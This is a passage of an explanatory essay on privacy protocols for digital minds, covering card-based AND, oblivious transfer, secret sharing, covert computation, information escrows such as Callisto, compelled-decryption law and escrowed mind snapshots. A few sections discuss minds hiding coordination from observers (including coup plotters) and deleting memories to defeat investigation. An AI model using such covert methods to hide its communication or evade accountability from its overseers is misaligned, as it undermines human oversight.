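A party that says no already knows the result will be no, so it learns nothing from the announcement. A party that says yes always learns the other's answer, because the result then matches that answer. *AND Protocols Using Only Uniform Shuffles* (Ruangwises and Itoh, 2018) points out that this is inevitable. If Vera says yes and her partner says no, she learns that she was turned down, but her partner does not learn that she asked.

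### The five-card trick

In 1989, Bert den Boer showed that two people can compute AND with five playing cards, three black and two red, with identical backs. *Confidentiality in a Card-Based Protocol Under Repeated Biased Shuffles* (Kim and Cetinkaya, 2025) describes his method.

1. Each player takes one black card and one red card. The third black card goes face down on the table.
2. One player puts two cards face down to the left of the middle card, and the other puts two to the right. To say yes, a player puts the red card on the outside. To say no, the player puts it next to the middle card.
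3. The players gather the cards into a pile without changing their order. Each player in turn, out of the other's sight, moves some cards from the top of the pile to the bottom. The number should be 0, 1, 2, 3 or 4, with equal chances.
4. They lay the cards face up in a circle. If the two red cards are side by side, both players said yes.

With R for red and B for black, two yeses give the row RBBBR, whose red cards are next to each other when the row is joined into a circle. The other three combinations of answers give RBBRB, BRBBR and BRBRB, which all form the same circle, with one black card between the reds on one side and two on the other. Moving cards from top to bottom rotates the circle, which preserves the result and hides which row the players started with.

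The trick depends on the cut sometimes moving no cards, but Kim and Cetinkaya point out that people asked to cut a pile tend to move something. Suppose a single player does the cutting and always moves at least one card. A partner that said no and knows this habit can tell that the row it sees is not the starting row. One time in four, this reveals Vera's answer. Repeating the cut soon fixes the problem. After three such cuts, a partner that began with even odds on her answer can be at most 52 per cent sure of it.

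### The same result without cards

Digital minds can use *secure two-party computation*, which lets two parties compute a result from their private inputs while revealing nothing about those inputs except what follows from the result. To compute AND, which is "yes" only if both answers are yes, the partner can encrypt two messages, the first containing "no" and the second containing its true answer. Vera can open only one, and the partner can't tell which. If her answer is no, she opens the first and learns nothing about the partner's answer. If her answer is yes, she opens the second and tells the partner the result.

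The small numbers used earlier show why Vera can read only one message. In this example, nobody knows which power of 2 leaves a remainder of 13 on division by 23. Vera must send two numbers, one for each message, whose product leaves 13. If she wants the second message, she can pick the exponent 4 for it, which gives 16. The first number must then be 8, because 8 × 16 = 128 leaves 13. The partner encrypts each message so that reading it requires the exponent that produces its number. If Vera knew both exponents, she could add them to solve the discrete logarithm problem for 13. Cryptographers call this kind of exchange *oblivious transfer*.

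Larger computations often use *secret sharing*, which the UN (2023) explains in its handbook on privacy-preserving computation. A party splits each number into shares that look random on their own. For example, 73 and 68 are shares of 40 because their sum, 141, leaves a remainder of 40 when divided by 101. The parties compute with the shares and combine only the final ones.

A *private equality test* lets two parties learn whether they hold the same value. In one method, each party turns its value into a number, raises that number to a secret power and sends the result to the other party, which raises it to its own secret power. The order of the powers makes no difference, so equal values give equal results. *Private set intersection* extends this to finding the items two lists share. If Vera listed the companies she would join and a recruiter listed the companies it was hiring for, they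 would learn only which names were on both lists.

Neither party should use an equality test for a yes-or-no question. If Vera said no and the test reported that the answers differed, she would know that the partner had said yes.

### Feigned interest

The protocol does not stop a partner with no job to offer from saying yes anyway and finding out whether Vera plans to leave. *On the works of Avi Wigderson* (2023) describes cryptographers' usual defense against cheating, which is to require a zero-knowledge proof that each message follows correctly from the sender's secret input and the earlier messages. This forces the partner to follow the protocol, but the partner can still use a false answer as the secret input.

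Shoham and Tennenholtz (2005), in *Non-cooperative computation*, asked when self-interested players would give true inputs even to a trusted center. Their players want above all to learn the correct result, and then to keep others from learning it. When the center computes AND, a player whose true answer is no already knows the result, so it can say yes without losing anything, and will mislead the other player if that player also says yes. Honesty is therefore not an equilibrium, but Shoham and Tennenholtz prove that the center can make it one by paying a small sum to players who say no.

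But their players aren't curious about each other's answers. McGrew, Porter and Shoham added this curiosity as a motive in *Towards a General Theory of Non-Cooperative Computation*, and called it voyeurism. A player who puts voyeurism first always declares whichever input reveals more about the others' answers, which for AND is yes.

A payment may still work if the secret isn't too valuable. Suppose there is a 20 per cent chance that Vera says yes, and hiring her would be worth 50 to a partner that wants her. A partner that doesn't want her could sell the news of her plan to her employer for 15. Saying yes is then worth 10 on average to the first kind of partner and 3 to the second, so if saying no paid 5, only the second kind would say no. If the news were worth 60, deterring the second kind would take a payment of more than 12, and the first kind would take the money too. The center would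 also have to keep the payments secret, since they reveal the answers, and stop people from collecting them by repeatedly saying no to strangers.

von Ahn, Hopper and Langford, in *Covert Two-Party Computation*, suggest making a false yes costly. When both sides say yes, the protocol could give them a certificate of mutual interest that neither can disown. In another of their examples, where two competitors compare records of computer attacks, the result includes a contract under which anyone who falsified the records owes a fine of perhaps a billion dollars. Vera's certificate could be a binding job offer. A partner that feigned interest would then have to employ her or pay damages, but she would have signed evidence of her plan in the hands of a partner that never wanted her.

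### Proving that a yes is genuine

A protocol can exclude some false inputs in advance. In *Enforcing Input Correctness via Certification in Garbled Circuit Evaluation* (Zhang, Blanton and Bayatbabolghani, 2017), an authority certifies the data that people enter. *Efficiently Enforcing Input Validity in Secure Two-party Computation* (Katz, Malozemoff and Wang, 2016) studies computations that go ahead only if each input passes a public test, such as carrying a third party's signature. Certification works for a date of birth but not for an intention, because no authority keeps a record of what people want.

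A mind that can prove its intentions doesn't need such a record. The protocol could require each party to prove the statement "either my hidden answer is no, or I intend to go ahead if we match". The proof would refer to a state fixed by a cryptographic commitment and, like the seller's "or" proof described earlier, would hide which half was true. Nobody could then say yes without intending to go ahead if there was a match, though a mind that was interested could still say no if it preferred not to reveal its interest.

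This protects Vera only if a digital mind also makes the partner's decision. Human managers cannot prove what they intend, so if they make the decision, the certificate or the fine is the best she can get.

Even between digital minds, a sincere yes may tell Vera little about whether she will be hired. The partner could edit a copy of its recruiting mind until the copy truly intended to hire her, let it take part in the protocol, and delete it after learning her answer. The proof would be valid, but Vera would also need evidence that the mind that said yes had the authority to hire her and would remain in charge. A recruiter that would gladly hire anyone can also learn the plans of every mind that takes part, because it can say yes to all of them without lying.

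Requiring proof also reduces Vera's privacy outside the protocol. Once she can prove to the partner that she would leave for another job, her employer can press her to prove that she would stay. A human caught answering a recruiter can claim she was only curious about the salary, but Vera could not, because the protocol would have rejected a yes given out of curiosity.

### Stopping after learning the result

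In the version with two encrypted messages, Vera learns the result first. If the partner said yes, Vera could tell it the result was no, or stop replying, and use what she knows to bargain with her present employer. A protocol has *complete fairness* if, whenever one party learns the result, the other does too.

Richard Cleve proved in 1986 that two parties cannot always achieve this. Makriyannis (2012) summarizes the result as the impossibility of agreeing on a random bit when one party may cheat. Suppose Vera and the partner each pick a random bit, and the result is heads if the bits differ. As they exchange messages, one party will get a good idea of the result before the other. If that party dislikes the likely result, it can shift the odds by stopping, because the other must then settle on heads or tails alone. For this reason, XOR, the function that outputs whether two bits differ,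 cannot be computed with complete fairness.

For two decades, cryptographers assumed the same was true of every interesting function. *Complete Fairness in Secure Two-Party Computation* (Gordon, Hazay and colleagues, 2008) showed that AND is an exception. In its protocol, a joint computation first gives each side scrambled pieces of the result. The two sides then swap pieces in a fixed order, so that if both said yes, the partner can read the result just before Vera can.

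If Vera stops early, the partner treats her answer as no, and she has learned nothing about its answer by then. If the partner stops before Vera has her result, she treats its answer as yes. Only a partner that said yes could have learned anything by that point, so Vera reaches the same result it did, and it gains nothing by stopping.

This default gives Vera the right conclusion but no signature. If the result should include a binding job offer, a partner that stops early could hold her signed acceptance while she holds nothing. An older remedy, *gradual release*, lets the parties exchange signed documents a little at a time, so that if one stops, both need a similar amount of computing to finish. Suppose each document is locked with an 80-bit key, and the parties reveal their keys one bit at a time. If the partner stops one bit ahead, with 40 bits still to guess, Vera has to guess 41, which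 takes twice as much computing. But if the partner's computers are a thousand times faster and finish in a day, hers will need about five and a half years.

The parties could instead give their documents to an outside referee that releases both together. They can usually do without the referee by exchanging the documents directly and calling it in only if one party stops partway through. The referee has to be trustworthy, but it needs far less power than an inspector because it holds two signed statements and doesn't examine either party's mind.

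### Escrows for people who do not want to go first

Human institutions have mostly left the whole task to a trusted intermediary. *Information Escrows* (Ayres and Unkovic, 2012) describes intermediaries that accept sensitive information and forward it only under conditions set in advance. A *shared-interest escrow* could tell two colleagues that they are attracted to each other, without either making an open approach that might itself be harassment. An *allegation escrow* could hold a sexual harassment complaint until at least one other person accuses the same individual. Both reduce what Ayres and Unkovic call the first-mover disadvantage, which keeps people silent when each would speak if someone else did.

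The American nonprofit Callisto runs a system of this kind for survivors of sexual assault at colleges. As its head explains in Tech Matters' *Breaking the Silence*, a survivor enters the state where the assault happened and as many identifiers of the perpetrator as she knows, such as a phone number or a social media account. The system encrypts these before they reach its servers, and they stay encrypted unless another survivor identifies the same person. Callisto then has a confidential advocate contact the survivors, who decide whether to come forward, alone or together. A match doesn't trigger a report to the college or the police.

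Callisto's *Revolutionizing Support for Survivors of Sexual Assault* reports that over half a million students on 38 campuses had access to its services by the end of the 2021–22 academic year. In fall 2023, Callisto opened the system to every college in the United States. Survivors in 49 states have since created accounts, and Callisto reports some matches in which three or more survivors named the same perpetrator. Its *YOU did this! SAAM 2025 Recap* (2025) reports accounts at 477 campuses. These are Callisto's own figures, and they measure use of the system, not whether it has led to more repeat offenders being held to account. Culture of Respect's *Callisto Vault* rates the evidence for the program as "Emerging".

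Feigned input is a danger here too. An offender with a college email address could enter his own phone number to see if anyone had named him, although he would then have to deal with the advocate. An allegation escrow for digital minds could exclude him by requiring proof that the accuser remembers the assault, as long as nobody had edited the memory. The escrow should also count copies that share the memory as a single witness. Otherwise, if Vera copied herself after an assault, two minds would sincerely remember it, and one event would satisfy a rule requiring two accusers.

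### Hiding the attempt

Suppose Vera asks her partner to run a secure computation to find out whether they both want her to change jobs. By asking, she has already revealed most of what she wanted to hide. Cryptographers have used the AND function to describe romantic matching since at least 1987, the date of a paper that Finney (1996) quoted on a mailing list. Von Ahn and colleagues point out that this example has the same flaw.

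Their remedy, *covert computation*, hides the protocol inside ordinary conversation. Its messages look like random data, and each party disguises them as the messages it would have sent anyway. The public description of the protocol fixes the starting point, for example the first message after five o'clock, so nobody has to propose running it. If both take part and the result is yes, they both learn this. Otherwise, neither can tell whether the other was taking part or just chatting. *On the Round Complexity of Covert Computation* (Goyal and Jain, 2010) studies versions for several parties, in which the result is revealed only if everyone took part and the result is favorable to all.

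Hiding an ordinary protocol in the same way would fool outsiders but not the participants, who could decode the messages and see whether they made sense. Exchanging zero-knowledge proofs would also reveal the attempt, so von Ahn and colleagues avoid them. Vera could still prove her intention by including a certificate of it in her input. The hidden computation would check both parties' certificates and return "yes" only if both were valid.

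A related tool, the *secret handshake*, lets two members of a group recognize each other while a non-member learns nothing about who belongs. Von Ahn and colleagues imagine an American and an Israeli agent who have infiltrated the same terrorist cell. Each wants to find the other, but asking the wrong person could be fatal. In a covert version of the handshake, the agents would use their signed credentials as inputs, and a real terrorist would never know that anyone had asked.

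Digital minds could get much of this protection more simply by running the matching protocol with everyone on a fixed schedule, so that taking part revealed nothing. A company of a thousand minds would have to run it for 499,500 pairs each time.

### Conspirators

Von Ahn and colleagues also list planning a coup, cheating at cards and negotiating illegal contracts among the possible uses. Suppose ten officers in a garrison of a hundred would join a coup. If one of them sounds out a colleague at random, he has a 91 per cent chance of picking someone who might report him. Covert matching would remove this risk, which is one of the main things that stops the ten from finding one another. It would do the same for ten workers who wanted to form a union under a hostile employer, and nothing in the protocol distinguishes the two groups.

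In an ordinary matching protocol, an undercover police officer can falsely say yes to a coup and find out who else wants one, so conspirators can never be sure of one another. If the protocol required proof of intention, the officer could not join. A society of digital minds might therefore prefer to leave some answers unprovable. The custodian of a second key, described earlier as a way to limit pressure to prove loyalty, could approve proofs that a mind wants a job and refuse proofs that it wants to overthrow the government. But under a despot, the custodian might also refuse proofs from union organizers.

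## Compelled proofs and the privilege against self-incrimination

Suppose the partner's designs turn up at a competitor, and prosecutors suspect that Vera stole them. The prosecutors want to show that she already meant to copy the designs when the partner gave her access to them. On the first day of the project she published a cryptographic commitment to her state, so a zero-knowledge proof could settle the question. The prosecutors ask a court to order one, pointing out that it would reveal a single fact and keep her plan to leave her employer private.

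Under the Fifth Amendment to the US Constitution, nobody "shall be compelled in any criminal case to be a witness against himself". As Cohen (2024) explains in *Crypto & Law (part 2)*, this privilege covers an act only if it is compelled, incriminating and "testimonial", which roughly means that it communicates something from the person's mind. Whether a digital mind would have the privilege is an open question. If Vera has the same rights as a human defendant, the dispute is whether a proof is testimonial.

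### Blood samples, tax papers and wall safes

In *Schmerber v. California* (1966), the police had a doctor take blood from a driver who objected. The Supreme Court allowed this because blood is physical evidence, and giving it communicates nothing. Courts treat fingerprints and voice samples the same way. But the Court warned that a lie detector test, which also measures the body, may be a way of extracting testimony.

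In *Fisher v. United States* (1976), the Supreme Court held that the privilege did not cover the contents of the tax papers at issue, because nobody had forced the taxpayers to create them. Handing the papers over would still confirm that they existed, that the taxpayer had them and that they were the ones demanded. The Court let the government demand them anyway, because their existence and location were a "foregone conclusion". The admission would add little or nothing to what the government knew, and the government was not relying on the taxpayer to tell the truth.

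In *Doe v. United States* (1988), prosecutors wanted a suspect to sign a form directing any bank at which he "may" have an account to release its records. The Court allowed this too, because the form did not state that any account existed. Cohen contrasts it with an invented form that mentions "my account" at a named bank. Signing that form would have confirmed that the account existed. Justice Stevens, dissenting, thought that a suspect might have to surrender the key to a strongbox but not reveal the combination to a wall safe. The majority accepted the distinction but thought the form was more like the key.

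The Supreme Court used the comparison again in *United States v. Hubbell* (2000). Webster Hubbell had answered a very broad demand for documents with 13,120 pages, which prosecutors then used to build a new case against him. They had not known the papers existed, and he had to use his own mind to find and sort them, so the Court thought producing them was closer to revealing a combination. In a separate opinion, which Ormsbee (2025) cites in *Opening Pandora's Phone*, Justice Thomas suggested that the privilege might originally have covered handing over any incriminating evidence. If the Court adopted that view, Vera could refuse to provide the proof however a judge classified it.

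### Passwords and fingerprints

Courts already face a milder version of Vera's case when the police want a suspect to unlock a phone. *Can the Government Compel Decryption?* (Cohen, Scheffler and Varia, 2022) lists four state supreme courts that ruled differently. Massachusetts lets courts order suspects to enter their passwords, and Indiana does not. New Jersey has even made a suspect disclose the password itself, while Pennsylvania refuses to compel passwords.

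In an abstract reproduced in PogoWasRight's *Compelled Decryption and the Privilege Against Self-Incrimination*, the law professor Orin Kerr argues that entering a password implies only "I know the password". Under his proposed rule, a suspect must enter the password if the government can independently prove that the suspect knows it. He argues that the files this makes readable do not matter, just as opening a door is not a statement about the treasure behind it.

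But a phone may use *deniable encryption*, in which a second, "duress" password opens a harmless set of files and hides the rest. To prevent this, a Massachusetts court ordered a suspect not to enter a fake password. Cohen and colleagues object that the court could not check whether he had obeyed, so it was still relying on his honesty.

Courts have also divided over fingerprints. In *United States v. Payne* (2024), the federal appeals court for the Ninth Circuit held that unlocking a phone with a fingerprint was not testimonial because it "required no cognitive exertion" (quoted in Troutman Pepper Locke, 2025). In January 2025, the appeals court in Washington, D.C., decided the other way in *United States v. Brown*. The court reasoned that a suspect who opened his phone on command had confirmed that it was his and that he could get into it, as Biometric Update's *Biometric privacy on trial*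 explains. It excluded the evidence from the phone and everything derived from it. The Supreme Court had apparently not settled the matter by late 2026, so the answer still depends on where the police seize the phone.

English law is much less protective of passwords. Under the Regulation of Investigatory Powers Act 2000, a suspect who refuses a lawful demand for an encryption key can go to prison for up to two years, or five if the case involves national security or child indecency. In *R v S and A* (2008), the Court of Appeal compared such a key to the key of a locked drawer, which exists whatever the suspect wants. It accepted that the privilege might still apply if knowing the key was itself incriminating. Elsewhere, according to Elcomsoft's *Digital Rights vs. State Power*, a common compromise is to compel suspects to unlock devices with a fingerprint or face, but not to reveal passwords.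 Elcomsoft sells tools for getting into locked devices, so it has an interest in the subject.

### What the government already knows

A judge who applies the foregone conclusion exception has to decide what the government "knows". Scheffler (2021), in *How a cryptographic definition of “knowledge” can help*, explains that cryptographers treat someone as knowing a thing if she could produce it. Suppose a court orders a suspect to bring in her plane ticket. If a friend has told the police that the ticket is in her desk drawer, they could fetch it themselves, so she tells them nothing new by handing it over.

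Scheffler and Varia (2021), in *Protecting Cryptography Against Compelled Self-Incrimination*, made this precise with a simulator, the same device that defines zero knowledge. Cohen sets out the test in three steps:

1. The government presents its evidence, which rules out some possible states of the world and of the suspect's mind.
2. It specifies the act that it wants to compel.
3. It supplies a simulator, a program that can use anything in the world except the suspect's mind. The testimony is a foregone conclusion if, in every case that fits the evidence, nobody could tell the simulator's result from the result of the real act.

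Suppose the court orders Vera to encrypt her password with a new random key and hand over the result. The simulator can encrypt a zero instead, and nobody can tell the difference without the key. The court could therefore compel this act but would gain nothing from it. Decrypting her files is different, because a simulator without her password cannot produce their contents unless the government has another source, such as an unencrypted backup. Scheffler and Varia prove that decryption often fails their test. They also find that secure multi-party computation, which includes Vera's private matching with her partner, is particularly exposed to such orders, and they design versions that resist them.

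Under this test, prosecutors could compel Vera's proof only when they would learn nothing from it. If their evidence already shows that she meant to copy, they could imitate the proof themselves, so the court could order it. If the evidence leaves the question open, she could produce a valid proof in some of the possible cases and not in others. A simulator without access to her mind could not determine which case applies, so it could not reliably imitate her response, and the court could not order the proof.

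Cohen and colleagues, including Scheffler and Varia, later proposed another definition. It requires the government to say in advance how it will check the act and to show that the suspect can pass the check. She may then do anything that passes. If the government cannot tell a duress password from the real one, she may use either. But if it knows that a certain file is on the phone, it can check for that file.

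| Compelled act | Scheffler and Varia | Cohen and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Decrypting files that the government cannot otherwise read | Often not allowed | Allowed if she knows the password, but she may use a duress password |
| Opening a cryptographic commitment | Not allowed if the contents are unknown | Generally allowed if she is known to be able to open it |
| Encrypting a secret with a new key | Allowed, but reveals nothing | She could encrypt anything she liked |

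The middle row is unfavorable to Vera. Cohen and colleagues prove that if a cryptographic commitment to a secret has only one possible opening, and the suspect can open it, the government can obtain the result of any calculation on that secret. They expect the same to hold if a second opening exists but is too hard to find. An order to "prove that you meant to copy" would still fail, because Vera could not obey it if she had not meant to. The prosecutors would have to word it as "prove that you did or that you did not, whichever is true", which she could obey in either case.

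She would have been safer if she had never published the cryptographic commitment. The government could still have ordered her to make one, but it could not have checked whether it contained her real state or a string of zeros. Publishing the commitment let her partner verify her promise, but it would also let prosecutors verify whether she had obeyed an order.

The two definitions draw on different phrases from *Fisher*. Scheffler and Varia start from the requirement that the act add little or nothing to the government's information, and Cohen and colleagues start from the requirement that the government not rely on the suspect's truthfulness. With tax papers, the two requirements usually gave the same result. A sound proof about a mind can fail the first and meet the second, because the government can learn something entirely new from it without having to trust the person who gives it.

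### Taking only one bit

The prosecutors might answer that this is too legalistic. A phone search exposes years of messages, whereas Vera's proof would reveal one bit, and she has less reason to refuse the more private the proof is. The public also has an interest in solving crimes. *The Fifth Amendment, Encryption, and the Forgotten State Interest* points out that governments have long seized incriminating papers, and that encryption may now put the same papers out of reach.

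But the privilege has never depended on how much a suspect reveals. "Did you mean to steal the designs?" is a yes-or-no question, and a court cannot force a human defendant to answer it. A single bit can also do serious damage. If everyone agrees that Vera had the designs and that somebody copied them, her intention may be the only thing left to decide.

A compelled proof is worse for Vera than a compelled password, as Kerr's metaphor of the treasure behind the door shows. When a suspect unlocks a phone, the act implies only a trivial statement, and the valuable evidence is in files that she created voluntarily. If Vera proves *P*, however, the statement "*P* is true of me" is itself the valuable evidence. The foregone conclusion exception covers only what an act implies. Cohen and colleagues note that the government cannot compel an explicit statement even if it already knows the answer.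 Their proof that the government can reach Vera's committed secret therefore helps the prosecutors only if a court treats her proof as an act and not a statement.

The best argument the prosecutors could make is that the fact was already in Vera's stored state, so she is only surrendering it, as the taxpayers surrendered their papers. But that argument would also apply to human memory, which is in the brain before anyone asks about it, and the privilege still protects a person from having to report what they remember. Vera is still making a report, even though its mathematical guarantee makes it more useful to the prosecution.

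One-bit orders can also add up, like the narrow proofs discussed earlier. If a court allowed one such order because it was small, it would need another reason to refuse the next.

The size of the disclosure matters more when the government already has the right to look. If a judge has lawfully approved a search of Vera's whole archive, proving one fact instead would be much less intrusive, and she might prefer it. The prosecution could have to provide proofs in return. *SoK* (2025), a survey of research that combines computer science and law, describes work on using zero-knowledge proofs to verify properties of the software that investigators use. A court could ask the prosecution for a zero-knowledge proof that its search tested only the approved question.

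The privilege also leaves large gaps, because it covers only answers that could help to convict someone. Suppose Vera's employer sues to stop her from joining a rival, and the judge orders her to prove whether she plans to leave. Planning to change jobs is not a crime, so the privilege would not help her. Prosecutors can also remove the privilege by granting immunity, which stops them from using an answer against the person who gave it. Anyone who wants to keep their intentions private for the sake of privacy itself would need a different law.

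### A document, a body or a thought

In the American cases, courts sort evidence into physical things, papers and testimony. In *Incriminating Thoughts*, the legal scholar Nita Farahany proposed four finer categories for evidence from human brains.

| Category | Human example | Vera's equivalent |
|---|---|---|
| Identifying | A fingerprint | The public key that identifies her |
| Automatic | A change in heart rate | A probe's reading while she looks at the designs |
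| Memorialized | A diary or a memory | Her stored record of the first day of the project |
| Uttered | An answer, spoken aloud or silently | Her reply when someone asks if she meant to copy |

With a human suspect, these kinds of evidence usually require different procedures. A nurse can draw blood without asking anything, but only the suspect can answer a question. In Vera's case, the prosecutors could learn about the same intention from an automatic reaction, a stored record or an answer, and they would obtain each by running a calculation on the same file. If the law protected only the answer, they would use one of the others.

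Treating Vera's memories as papers would leave her with no private thoughts to keep back, though this analogy is the most tempting because her memories are stored data. *Fisher* denied protection to the taxpayers' papers because nobody had made them write anything. Unlike a diarist, who can keep a thought out of her diary, Vera cannot remember the first day of the project without storing it somewhere. The English comparison with a locked drawer would have the same result, since her stored state exists regardless of what she wants.

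Bodily evidence such as blood is not a much better model, because it involves no thinking and an intention is a thought in any ordinary sense of the word. The lie detector is a closer comparison, and judges have already used it in simpler cases. Biometric Update's *U.S. judge allows law enforcement to compel suspect to unlock smartphone* mentions a California judge who compared unlocking a phone with a face or finger to a lie detector response and treated both as testimony. If unlocking a phone with a finger can count as testimony, a probe for guilty intentions surely should too.

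It would make more sense to classify the evidence by what it reveals than by how the government gets it. A question about Vera's intention would then have the same protection whether she answered it, proved the answer or submitted to a sealed inspection. This would also close a loophole in *Doe*. Under a literal reading of that case, a court could order her to sign a form saying "I direct any machine that may hold my state to report whether it satisfies *P*", because the form asserts nothing. The inspector would then report what she could have refused to say.

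Even this approach protects her only from having to help. If her employer holds a readable copy of her state, the government can demand it from the employer. Scheffler and Varia's simulator may use anything outside the suspect's mind, so with that copy it could answer the question without her. The definition would then protect her only if a court counts a stored copy of a mind as part of the mind.

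### How silence can help the innocent

All of this assumes that a right to silence is worth having. Jeremy Bentham thought it mainly helped the guilty, since an innocent person would want to speak. In *The Right to Silence Helps the Innocent* (2000), Daniel Seidmann and Alex Stein used game theory to argue that innocent people benefit from the right even if they never use it.

Suppose the police question a hundred suspects, half of them guilty. The innocent ones all tell the truth. A guilty suspect can lie, but a witness has a 40 per cent chance of exposing the lie. If silence counts as guilt, all fifty guilty suspects may as well lie. Now suppose silence does not count as guilt, and forty of them stay silent because they think it is safer.

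| | Silence counts as guilt | Silence does not count |
|---|---|---|
| Guilty suspects who lie | 50 | 10 |
| Lies that witnesses expose | 20 | 4 |
| Lies that survive | 30 | 6 |
| True stories | 50 | 50 |
| Chance that a surviving story is true | 63% | 89% |

Innocent suspects say the same thing with or without the right to silence, but a jury has much better reason to believe them when the right exists. Guilty suspects then do better by staying silent than by imitating innocent ones.

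The table also shows a drawback of the right to silence. Witnesses expose sixteen fewer lies, and some of the suspects who would have told them will go free. The benefit also depends on guilty suspects staying silent, and many talk to the police anyway. Innocent people may stay silent too, for instance to hide an affair, and then the right protects them directly but doesn't make them more believable.

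A reliable way to prove innocence would remove the problem that Seidmann and Stein's argument addresses. If every innocent mind could prove that it never meant to steal, a guilty one would gain nothing by telling the same story without a proof. Innocent minds would then be believed whether or not guilty ones stayed silent.

The argument still holds if some innocent minds have no proof, perhaps because known methods cannot handle their networks. Suppose 45 of the fifty innocent suspects can prove their innocence and five cannot. If silence counts as guilt, there are thirty surviving lies alongside the five true stories, so an unproved story has only a 14 per cent chance of being true. If silence does not count, only six lies survive and the chance rises to 45 per cent. The right to silence still multiplies the odds in favor of these five suspects by five, but the spread of proofs has made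 them so much less believable that this may not be enough to protect them.

One older reason for the privilege is that without it, a suspect must choose between lying, incriminating herself and going to prison for silence, a choice lawyers call the "cruel trilemma". A sound proof system would remove the option of lying, but it is hard to see how that would make the remaining choice less cruel.

### When a refusal counts as evidence

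A court could allow Vera to refuse but still treat her refusal as evidence against her. In *Griffin v. California* (1965), the Supreme Court forbade prosecutors and judges to tell jurors that a defendant's failure to testify is evidence of guilt. In *Baxter v. Palmigiano* (1976), the Court allowed that inference outside criminal trials, so Vera's refusal could hurt her if her partner sued her. In *South Dakota v. Neville* (1983), the Court let prosecutors tell a jury that a driver had refused a blood-alcohol test. If judges decided that a proof was more like a blood sample than testimony, Vera's refusal could count against her even in a criminal trial.

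Since 1994, jurors in England have been able to draw conclusions from a defendant's silence when she relies on a fact she could reasonably have mentioned to the police earlier, or when she refuses to testify. They may not convict on silence alone.

A refusal to give a proof is weaker evidence of guilt when more innocent minds would also refuse. Suppose the other evidence gives a 20 per cent chance that Vera is guilty, and that every guilty mind would refuse. If one innocent mind in ten would refuse too, her refusal raises the chance to 71 per cent. If half would refuse, it rises only to 33 per cent, and if all would, it stays at 20 per cent. A firm rule against inferring guilt from a refusal could therefore be partly justified by its own effects, because innocent minds that value their privacy could refuse without fear, and their refusals would make everyone else's less suspicious.

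The privilege does not stop defendants from volunteering proofs. Innocent defendants would offer them, and jurors would notice who had not, which is the unraveling described earlier. Banning such proofs would relieve the pressure on other defendants, as a ban on loyalty proofs might for employees. But few courts would want to exclude an innocent person's best evidence, since a defendant who cannot prove her innocence may go to prison, a far greater harm than the training an employee may miss if she cannot prove her loyalty.

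Vera might instead make herself unable to answer by deleting the relevant memories and the data that opens her cryptographic commitment. An American prosecution is already testing how far people may go in destroying their own data. Reason's *Border Agents Can Lie to Search Your Phone* (2026) reports that border agents stopped Samuel Tunick in January 2025 and asked for his phone password. He apparently gave them a code that erased the phone, and prosecutors charged him under a law against destroying property to prevent its seizure. His lawyers argue that the agents violated his constitutional rights when they obtained the code. According to SC Media's *Man charged for using phone's 'duress' password to wipe data* (2026), the case is believed to be the first of its kind in the United States.

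An expert cited in Reason thinks that travelers who erase their phones before a trip would have a much better defense, because they are not trying to defeat an imminent search. By the same reasoning, Vera would have to delete the memories before anyone suspected her, perhaps routinely at the end of every project. If she were innocent, she would then have destroyed her best evidence. The deletion would also achieve little if someone else still held a snapshot of her from the first day.

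## Snapshots of a mind held in escrow for disputes

Vera could also hand over such a snapshot on purpose. Her partner could then test her promise after the event, and nobody would read her mind unless the partner accused her of breaking the promise.

1. Vera and the partner agree on the promise, the one question that an adjudicator may ask, the evidence needed to start a dispute, and an expiry date.
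2. On the day she promises, Vera stores a mental snapshot, encrypts it with a key she uses for nothing else, and publishes a cryptographic commitment to it. An archive keeps the encrypted file.
3. She splits the key into five pieces and gives one to each of five holders. Any three pieces are enough to rebuild it.
4. If the partner's designs turn up at a competitor, the partner presents its evidence. If the evidence meets the agreed standard, three holders send their pieces to the adjudicator.
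5. The adjudicator decrypts the snapshot, checks it against the cryptographic commitment, asks the question and announces the answer.
6. If no dispute arises, the holders erase their pieces on the expiry date, which leaves the file unreadable.

If the adjudicator asks whether Vera meant to copy, a mind that had deliberately left the matter open would pass, so it's better to ask whether she had decided not to copy. The snapshot can't show what she did after it was taken. A second snapshot from the end of the project would contain any memory of copying, unless she had deleted it, so the agreement could treat any gap in her memories of the project as a breach.

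### Why hardly anyone needs to open a snapshot

Copying raises Vera's payoff by 2, from 3 to 5. If copying leads to a dispute with probability *d*, and losing the dispute lowers her payoff by *F*, she is worse off copying when *dF* is greater than 2. With a one in ten chance of a dispute, any penalty above 20 will deter her, provided the adjudicator always finds the truth.

An ordinary fine works the same way, so the snapshot is useful only if it makes disputes easier to settle. Suppose a court without a snapshot could trace the leak to Vera in only one dispute in five, because other people had seen the designs too. The fine would then have to exceed 2/(0.1 × 0.2) = 100. If the adjudicator is right 95 per cent of the time with a snapshot, a fine of just over 21 is enough.

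Few snapshots need to be opened if the penalty deters minds from breaking their promises. If 10,000 minds make such promises and all keep them, a few partners will still see something like their own designs elsewhere and start a dispute. If one partner in a hundred does so, adjudicators open 100 snapshots, and the other 9,900 expire unread. An honest mind has a 1% chance of facing a dispute, a 5% chance of a wrong verdict if she does, and a loss of 21 if the verdict is wrong. Her expected loss is therefore about 0.01, far less than the 2 she gains from being trusted.

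But the adjudicators would find against about five of those hundred minds, all innocent because nobody copied anything. The certifier had the same problem with the minds it failed. If adjudicators made mistakes independently, requiring a second one to agree would cut wrong verdicts to one dispute in 400 and raise the necessary fine only to a little over 22.

The threat is weaker against a copier who expects nobody to notice. If only one theft in a hundred leads to a dispute, the fine has to exceed 210, which may be more than Vera owns. A fine would not deter a copy of her that plans to delete itself after selling the designs, so the partner would also want her employer to be liable.

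### Splitting the key

*How to Share a Secret* (Shamir, 1979) starts with a puzzle about eleven scientists who want to lock up their documents so that any six of them can open the cabinet. Padlocks would require 462 locks and 252 keys per scientist, while Shamir's solution gives each person a single number.

It relies on the fact that three points determine a curve of the form *a* + *bx* + *cx*². Suppose Vera's key is 7. She picks two random numbers, 3 and 2, and forms the curve 7 + 3*x* + 2*x*². As in the earlier examples, she keeps only the remainder after dividing by 23. Each holder gets the value of the curve at one point.

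| Holder (*x*) | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Piece | 12 | 21 | 11 | 5 | 3 |

The key is the curve's value at 0, and any three holders can find it. The first three holders multiply the first piece by 3, subtract 3 times the second, and add the third. This gives 36 − 63 + 11 = −16, and adding 23 gives the key, 7.

Two holders who combine their pieces learn nothing about the key. The first two know that their pieces are 12 and 21, but a key of 8 would also fit if the third piece were 12 instead of 11. Every other possible key fits too, each with a different third piece.

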